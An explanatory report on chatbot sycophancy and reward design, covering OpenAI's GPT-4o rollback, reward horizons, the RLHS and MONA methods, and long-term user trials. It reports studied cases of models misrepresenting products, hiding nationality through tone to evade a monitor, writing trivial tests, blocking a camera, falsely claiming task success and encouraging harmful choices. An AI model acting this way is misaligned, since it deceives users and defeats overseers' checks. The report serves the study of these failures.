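A longer A/B test might not have helped, because it would have collected more of the same ratings and return rates. A user who comes back every day because they have grown dependent on the chatbot counts as a success, however long the test lasts. Users might eventually have tired of the flattery, as Facebook's users seem to have tired of clickbait, but OpenAI withdrew the update too soon to tell.

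It is less certain that a sycophancy test would have stopped the launch. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests," but he also asked what they would have shown. OpenAI had already released GG and at the time did not treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Still, a score showing that HH was much worse than GG would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling. Lambert argues that researchers naturally trust measurements over gut instincts, and that having so many measurements makes it easy to believe nothing is missing.

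The short window helps explain how the flattery got into the model, because a thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading a reply, before they have acted on the advice. The window matters more for the crises. Some of them developed over weeks, so a test that scored one reply at a time could have missed them even if it had caught HH.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an extra trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle changes to its models. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction," which would require a way to train on feedback that arrives later.

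OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy, using conversations like those on ChatGPT, and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. This is the change OpenAI has described in most detail, and it did not involve waiting longer. It supports the view that the main thing missing in April was a measurement of sycophancy.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 again, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the update led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. The company also introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance.

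In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. But it still looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Monthly returns are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, but neither distinguishes usefulness from dependence.

### Whether sycophancy fell

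OpenAI measured considerably less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement, because a model trained to score well on one measure of sycophancy may improve less on others. However, psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media also compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations.

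The industry as a whole shows no such improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. In each message, a user described a decision and which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend among models released since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

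These results are compatible with OpenAI's, because a model can stop calling users geniuses and still mostly give them arguments for what they already want to do. Conlon and Schwardmann also accessed the models through the developer API, with their own instructions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared API access with the consumer chat products and found that social sycophancy differed between them.

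Sycophancy also does not always distort decisions. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to an ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic had no such effect. These were single conversations about tasks such as investing or sharing money, so they are poor evidence of how confiding in a chatbot for months affects someone.

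### The cost in usage

Some users disliked GPT-5 and found it colder. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI responded by making it "warmer and friendlier" and adding a choice of personalities, all of which it said met its internal standard for sycophancy. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% by year's end.

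ChatGPT nevertheless kept growing. It had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback, and Palazzolo and Drew later reported 910 million in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but did so only in 2026. Stronger competition could explain the delay at least as well as lower sycophancy.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that users want more flattery than they already get. Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the more sycophantic chatbot again, a difference that could easily be chance, and they rated it slightly less useful. They also preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. HH's success in the A/B test may not contradict these findings, because HH differed from its rivals in many ways and people may want something different from a chatbot when they discuss their own lives. OpenAI probably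 lost some devoted users by reducing sycophancy (0.1% of users still used GPT-4o daily shortly before its retirement in February 2026), but there is little evidence of a large overall loss.

### The mechanisms at work

Reward selection best explains the sycophancy of the April update. OpenAI rewarded replies that users liked at the time, and training made flattery more common although nobody had asked for it. User ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy in general, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several families of models at successive stages of training and found that preference training was not primarily responsible. Some forms of sycophancy were present before that stage, and others rose sharply when developers tuned the models on example answers. Adding user ratings to the reward could still have made an already sycophantic model worse.

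Late detection played little part in the April update, because the flattery was visible before launch. It mattered more in the crises, which often built up over many conversations while OpenAI was not looking for them.

The evidence for misplaced payoff is mixed. Lambert thinks the update was a simple error in training and evaluation, and reports that the people who train chatbots' behaviour at leading companies are not trying to increase user retention. OpenAI was also publicly embarrassed within days, which gave it a strong reason to avoid a repeat. But users and their families bore most of the harm from the crises, while the company counted each day a user came back as a success. After OpenAI's study with MIT linked heavy use to worse outcomes, safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not act on the idea for months,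 partly because some colleagues doubted the study's quality.

Courts may yet make OpenAI bear more of these costs. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded its records on sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). Eight states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections that many other AI products lack.

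## How far ahead a training reward looks

Developers can reward a model for what happens later as well as for immediate reactions, such as the thumbs-up ratings used in GPT-4o's training. The reward horizon is how far into the future they count consequences. A longer horizon reduces the reward for flattery, but it can also reward a model for steering people toward whatever raises its score later. Two experiments published in January 2025 addressed different parts of this problem. One showed judges the consequences of advice, and the other limited how far ahead training lets a model plan.

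### Discounting later rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model takes a series of steps and can receive a reward after each one. A step might be a reply in a conversation or a command in a coding task. Training usually aims to maximize the discounted return,

R₀ + gR₁ + g²R₂ + … = Σ gᵗRₜ,

where Rₜ is the reward t steps from now and g, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The insurer's payoff formula has the same form, with retention and discounting together playing the part of g. When g is 0, only the current reward counts. Training on ratings of single replies is this case, with a horizon of one step.

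Suppose a chatbot can praise a user's bad plan (reply A) or point out its flaws (reply B). Reply A gets a reward of 1 now and -0.3 on each of the next ten days. Reply B gets 0.6 now and nothing afterward. With one step per day, the discounted returns are as follows.

| g | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | −0.76 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −2.00 | 0.60 |

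At g = 0.5, training still favours A, although A's eventual harm is three times its initial reward. The two replies score equally when g is about 0.57. That figure depends heavily on when the harm begins. If the ten bad days started on day 30, B would score higher only if g were above about 0.94. A developer could instead count every reward in full up to a cut-off and ignore the rest, but any cut-off before day 31 would favour A.

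Choosing a high g is much easier than finding out what the later rewards are and which reply caused them. If someone exchanges 200 messages with a chatbot over a month and ends up happier, it is unclear which replies training should reinforce. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes this trade-off for emotional support chatbots. A change from one turn to the next is easier to attribute to a particular reply but may miss delayed effects, while a long-run total includes those effects but also the influence of later replies. The paper's compromise is to simulate a fixed number of further turns after each reply and reward the improvement.

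### Showing the judge what happened next

In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way of rewarding advice for its consequences. People who rate advice on the spot must predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself affects their prediction. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating by raising false hopes.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a shopper who was choosing among three products, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see all the details, so the shopper had to ask. The shopper had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Liang and colleagues scored the result as "true utility": 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and up to 1 for buying one that met it, with a lower score if a cheaper product also met it.

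A larger language model played both the shopper and the judge, and compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 training examples. In one version, the judge gave its preference as soon as the shopper had decided, and in the other, only after it was shown how the purchase had turned out.

With immediate feedback, one chatbot reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. For the average to be that low, at least 71% of the simulated shoppers must have bought something that lacked what they needed. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was only 0.41, but true utility was +0.18, a large improvement but not far above the 0 that shoppers would get by buying nothing.

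The simulated outcomes do not have to be very accurate. If the simulator is not given the conversation, the chatbot cannot influence the simulator's errors and so gains nothing by lying. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, true utility was still +0.12.

They also derived how much a judge can miss by looking only N steps past the conversation. In comparing two options, the error is at most

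gᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − g).

If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor g is 0.9, the largest possible return is 10. A judge who gives immediate feedback sees no steps after the conversation (N = 0) and could misjudge the return by up to 9, compared with up to 0.38 for a judge who sees 30 more steps.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy something. Those who did learned whether their purchase met their requirement and chose to keep or return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot again.

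| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a test that relied on them would have barely distinguished a chatbot that misled people from one that mostly didn't. But the researchers assigned the participants' requirements, the chatbot's answers were written in advance, and the consequences arrived within minutes. The study is good evidence about false claims that a buyer can soon check, but much weaker evidence about advice on a career or a marriage, where a simulator would have to predict years of someone's life.

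### Limiting how far ahead the model plans

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is a Google DeepMind method for a different problem, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, with an early step setting up a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these hacks because it gives the early step credit for the later reward.

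MONA trains each step only on that step's own reward, so a step that sets up a later hack gets no reward from the hack. To keep the model doing useful preparation, an overseer also rewards each step for how much it seems likely to help with the rest of the task. The overseer predicts this without seeing what follows.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model first rewrote each loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

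The ordinarily trained model soon scored higher than was possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one case it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant, who was marked for rejection in the data, than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information. The monitor therefore probably didn't cause the hiding.

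In the second environment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests that poor programs passed. Training with MONA led to lower scores on the model's own tests but higher scores on independent ones.

The third was a simple grid game in which the model had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. It could score twice by blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast from the published results. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA led to the intended behaviour in 99.9% of runs and hacking in none.

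The researchers designed these environments to invite reward hacking, and they told the coding model that it was a "bad programmer" so that training would have room to improve it. The experiments show that MONA can remove a particular incentive, but not how often that incentive causes problems in practice.

### Separating the judge's view from the model's planning

RLHS changes what the judge knows, while MONA changes which rewards a step gets credit for. A developer can set these separately. (A model "plans" here only in the sense that training favours actions that pay off later, which need not involve any deliberate reasoning.)

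| Training method | What the judge considers | Later rewards that a step gets credit for |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of single replies | The reply as it reads now | None |
| Ratings added up over a conversation | Each reply as it reads now | Ratings of later replies |
| MONA | Predicted effects on the rest of the task | None |
| RLHS | Simulated consequences | Simulated outcomes, through the judge's rating |

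The second row is probably the most dangerous combination, because the model gains from influencing later ratings and the rater does not consider where the conversation is leading.

The two settings are no longer independent when the judge sees outcomes instead of predicting them, because a model rewarded for outcomes in effect plans as far ahead as those outcomes extend. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan environment by replacing the overseer's opinion of each rewrite with the score that resulted when a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision. Training still covered only one step, but hacking came back, because the model learned to write in a tone that led the frozen copy to use nationality.

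This result is a reason for caution about RLHS, which also rewards simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS directly and argue that overseers of highly capable models should judge by foresight and use other techniques to deal with sycophancy. They rank six ways of constructing the overseer's approval by safety. In the safest, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves. Judging by simulated outcomes ranks fourth or fifth, depending on who acts in the simulation, and the least safe way is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

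But MONA does not prevent sycophancy, because a model can flatter someone in a single reply without any earlier setup. RLHS therefore seems more useful for a chatbot that gives advice. MONA is more relevant when a model takes many actions and can interfere with how people or software later evaluate its work.

### Is a short horizon safer?

Experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) support the concern about planning. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one environment, a user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and came back after deciding. Users who had gone ahead reported a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to encourage users and leave out the risks. In another, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking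 failed. It learned to claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to go in such bad weather.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the first set-up is unrealistic, because they decided in advance that harmful choices would go well. It still shows how crediting a model for later ratings can give it a reason to influence a user's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current ones. Those include the overseer's approval, so a model could still gain by making a bad step look good.

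A model trained with a short horizon can still learn to manipulate users. Two of the four environments that Williams and colleagues built had only one reply per conversation. In one of these, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs, and some of them rated encouragement highly. The model learned to encourage those users even when they made up only 2% of all users, and it behaved properly with everyone else. A test that averaged results over all users could easily miss this. Using another language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

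The main argument against short horizons is that they limit what a model can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so it would have been difficult to produce with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation where nobody can reliably check the results. In January 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

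Short planning also depends heavily on the judge's foresight. In the example of replies A and B, a model trained one step at a time will give the candid reply only if the judge foresees enough of the bad days to score A below 0.6. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's foresight less accurate in the grid game, the model needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, although some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

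Heath tested a more realistic overseer that had learned from examples which actions led to intended behaviour and which to hacking. The best version produced no hacking, but the model behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so most of the shortfall may be due to lack of training. The short training also makes the absence of hacking not very reassuring, because a model that rarely learns to push a box into a hole may not have learned to block the camera either.

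### Rewards over whole conversations

A longer horizon can also help with problems more ordinary than deception. A chatbot rewarded for each reply separately has little reason to ask what the user wants, because a question looks less helpful than an answer. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by simulating up to three further turns after each reply and scoring the resulting conversation. The score combined task success, a penalty for length and another model's rating of how interactive the conversation was.

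In one example, a user wanted code to split a text file into words. The original model guessed at several details and removed common words without asking, and the final program was wrong. The trained model asked about these choices first. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and the amount of computation required.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. A reward that looks further ahead therefore doesn't have to keep users talking, at least when it penalizes length. In a separate test of question answering, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it also directly answered only 72% of clear questions, down from 90%.

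Nearly all such training relies on simulated users, because real conversations are slow and expensive to collect. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of the same assistant on conversations of up to five turns, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

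Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. In the user study of 283 people, however, this assistant did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58%. The role-playing model was too cooperative and predictable, so the assistant never had to deal with vague or awkward requests. Using a larger simulator helped only when it was trained on real messages.

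In further tests against the realistic simulator, the gap between assistants trained in these two ways grew as conversations got longer. This is a problem for any attempt to extend the horizon by simulation, because small errors in the simulated user's behavior may accumulate with every turn.

Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing simulator, but their assistant did improve with real people. This may be because they scored the final document partly by comparing it with a real article, while Suh and colleagues relied entirely on language models as judges. The two teams also trained different models, so it is unclear why their results differed.

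*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on the same set of tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more positive feedback and made the AI agents look more successful than they were with people. *SimulatorArena* (2025), by contrast, concludes that simulators given detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluations. But a simulator good enough to compare finished assistants may not be good enough for training, which tends to exploit whatever the simulator gets wrong. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), researchers are now also training simulators to rate each reply from the user's point of view.

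### Training on real users

Training on feedback from real users avoids the simulation problem, but most of that feedback is immediate. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emojis that users attached to replies. They chose hearts partly as a proxy for longer-term signals such as retention, which they considered much more difficult to model directly. New users whose rate of hearting replies was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

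In an A/B test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and it said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.7%, sometimes when the user had shown no sign of leaving. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training on hearts made the model more likely to end conversations. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts because they correlated with users coming back, but like PSA in prostate cancer, hearts may correlate with the later outcome without causing it.

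Longer tasks can provide better feedback, because users see more of the result before they react. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, trains its coding model on users' reactions. The reactions usually arrive within an hour, and the company can release an updated model every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

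Cursor's model also learned to avoid bad rewards by asking clarifying questions. The company penalized poor edits but not missing ones, so asking a question let the model put off a risky edit. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, had trained their assistant to ask more questions because this improved simulated conversations. Cursor noticed that its model was editing less and changed the reward. The company expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as tasks grow longer, since users will be judging finished work.

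Personal advice rarely has such a clear result. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that developers offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being, with rewards for outcomes such as less regret and steady progress toward a goal. Users could choose whether the model should carry out requests, think problems through with them or challenge them, and could overrule its objections. Psychologists already have questionnaires for several of the rewarded outcomes. But platforms rarely find out whether a conversation changed what someone did afterward, so a developer would have to follow up with users before it could train on their answers.

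## What changes in users over weeks and months

A few research teams have followed chatbot users for three to eight weeks to see whether the users change. Warm chatbots made people more attached without improving their wellbeing, and flattering ones left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Covert political persuasion, which many people fear, had very little effect. Studies have found mixed results on whether doctors lose skills after working with AI.

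### Why a one-session test misses these changes

A one-session test measures how a model behaves. To detect a change in a user's attachment, opinions or skills, a researcher has to measure the same person at least twice, some time apart. The researcher also needs a comparison group, because people's moods and opinions change for many reasons besides using the model.

One-session tests can still reveal a lot about a model. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations and checked the replies for behaviour that might encourage unhealthy attachment, such as flattering the user, claiming to have feelings or offering to replace human company. Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, had the lowest failure rate, at 13.8% of checks, while Grok-3, released 19 months earlier, failed 67.3%. But the test covers only what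 a judge can recognize in a reply and excludes long-term interaction, so it cannot show whether anyone becomes attached to these models.

Elapsed time matters too. Mitchell and colleagues point out that ten gloomy remarks spread over ten weeks may be more worrying than the same ten in one conversation.

The user may not notice the change either. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco et al., 2026) argues that if a chatbot gradually reshapes what someone cares about, the new feelings will seem like the person's own. If this is right, asking users whether a chatbot has changed them will miss some of the effect.

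Developers may not need a long trial for every new model. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that once experiments have linked a model's behaviour to an effect on people, developers can test for the behaviour alone. The behaviour would then be a surrogate endpoint, so developers would need evidence that changing it changes the later outcome.

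### Three ways to follow users

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of studying long-term effects.

| Design | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Shows whether the chatbot caused a change | Usually lasts only weeks; people drop out, and those who stay know that researchers are watching |
| Field study of real use | Natural behaviour, many users, sometimes long periods | Cannot separate the chatbot's effect from other causes; companies hold most of the data |
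| Simulated users | Cheap, and exposes nobody to harm | Become unrealistic over many sessions; cannot reveal a harm absent from the simulator's training data |

In one field study, OpenAI analyzed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and combined the results with user surveys. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that emotional conversations were rare and concentrated in a small group of users. Among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, those who often had such conversations were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. An average over all users would have hidden this group. But the analysis could not show whether ChatGPT had made these people attached or whether people inclined to become attached had sought it out.

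Simulated users are the weakest evidence on this question because they change only in the ways a language model predicts. They proved too cooperative even in five-turn training conversations, so there is little reason to trust them to show how people change over months. They are more useful for deciding what to look for in real people.

### Loneliness and dependence in the OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and MIT also ran a four-week randomized trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 11 a day each. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the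 team registered its research questions in advance, paid participants $100 for finishing, and used standard questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. Heavy use could make people lonelier, or lonely people could use a chatbot more.

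The first version of the results, published in March 2025, broke them down further. Voice was associated with better outcomes than text with brief use, but worse outcomes with prolonged daily use. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence. Participants decided how long to talk, so the comparisons by amount of use have the same weakness as the overall correlation.

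The OpenAI staff who doubted the study when colleagues proposed break reminders therefore had reason to question whether it showed causation. But a reminder is a small change, so a correlation may be reason enough to try one.

The absence of significant effects is weaker reassurance than it may seem. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it could not show whether people would have been less lonely without it. It could also have missed small effects. With n people in each of two groups, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is roughly

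1.96 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ. A rise of 0.2 would take someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile.) With about 327 people in each of the three modes, the margin is 0.15, or somewhat less after adjusting for how people scored at the start. Even a careful trial of this size could therefore overlook an effect that would matter across hundreds of millions of users.

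### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's warmth much as a drug trial varies a dose. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that makes it seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and taking a personal interest. As the model wrote, they added this pattern, multiplied by a number λ, to its activity. At λ = 0 the model behaved as usual, at 1 it was extremely warm, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Users cannot easily undo this by asking the chatbot to behave differently, though they can often undo the effect of written instructions that way.

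The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions for four weeks. Participants had a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday. Some discussed personal matters and others discussed political issues. About 89% finished.

In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm chatbots and half from people growing to like the cold ones. If both trends had continued, the difference would have disappeared after about six weeks. Participants did not find the warm chatbots more helpful at any stage.

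Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week people reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, and those with warm chatbots scored about 6 points higher on average. Sadness increased over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the warm chatbots, even though people felt less and less understood. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the trial. People with warm chatbots also ended the month about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship.

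Attachment and interest in companionship peaked at λ = 0.5, below the warmest setting, and extreme warmth seems to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models on the same scale and placed the typical 2025 release at about 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to the ordinary behaviour of the older model they used.

On average, warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated difference between warm and cold chatbots was zero, with a 95% range of 0.05 standard deviations either way. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations), but no worse than 1,506 other people who had talked to a chatbot only once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to a single conversation or a month of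 use, but the comparison suggests that a month of personal conversations did little good or harm.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who increasingly missed the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern that resembles addiction. They found it in 23% of participants, but 14% showed the reverse, and one person's ratings over four weeks are too noisy to support a diagnosis. Comparing groups is more informative. About one additional person developed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. This rose to about one for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one.

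First impressions were therefore a poor guide to later effects. A test after one session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth by nearly a factor of three. It could also have missed the effect on people's interest in AI companionship. That effect was clear after a month of use but undetectable in people who had talked to a chatbot only once, a month earlier, though a brief effect on the day itself may have faded. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations collect those ratings when warmth appeals to people most.

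### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested sycophancy over three weeks. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

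People in the sycophantic group became nearly as willing to seek personal advice from their chatbot as from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations.

Flattery from a chatbot may raise the standard by which people judge their friends. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to get someone close to them to understand it. In the three-week trial, the drop in satisfaction was associated with feeling almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people.

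The drop calls for some caution because Ibrahim and colleagues had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory outcome before the trial began. They found no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how well understood they felt by others, or how open they were to being wrong. The difference is also between two chatbots, so the neutral one may have raised satisfaction rather than the sycophantic one lowering it. But the trial was long enough to make a small harm plausible in ordinary users, not only in people already at risk of the crises reported among ChatGPT users.

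Early measurements were a better guide here than in the trial of warm chatbots, because the shift toward seeking advice from the chatbot appeared early and persisted. People also consistently rated the sycophantic conversations as more helpful, which would have counted in favour of sycophancy. The researchers had to ask about people's lives outside the conversations to find the possible harm.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots briefly and choose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, although they didn't find its advice more useful. This may be compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people had no demand for additional flattery, because the two studies used different baselines. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral chatbot less affirming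 than usual by using a second model to remove its validating language. People may want about as much affirmation as chatbots already give them, at least when discussing their own problems.

### Covert persuasion

A chatbot that steered users' opinions a little every day could, in theory, have a large effect over time. Earlier experiments found that one conversation with a chatbot can be very persuasive, but researchers had paid participants to have those conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics.

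Researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states. After a four-week introduction, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

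| | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 (95% range −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 (95% range 16.9 to 24.9) |

Covert persuasion had a weak effect partly because it rarely reached people. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers added an economics story to the daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations.

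Limited reach accounts for only a factor of about two in the difference, though. Being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for the people reached. This is about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, because a passing remark is less persuasive. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation about basic income, compared with 212 in open conversations.

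The effect did not seem to accumulate. Weekly surveys showed no clear upward trend, and people whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings to raise the topic heard more arguments but did not change their minds more. The estimated effect was larger among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours (0.099) than among those who had one in the last seven days (0.059). This comparison is weak evidence because the groups depended on what users chose to discuss, but it is consistent with an effect that fades within days.

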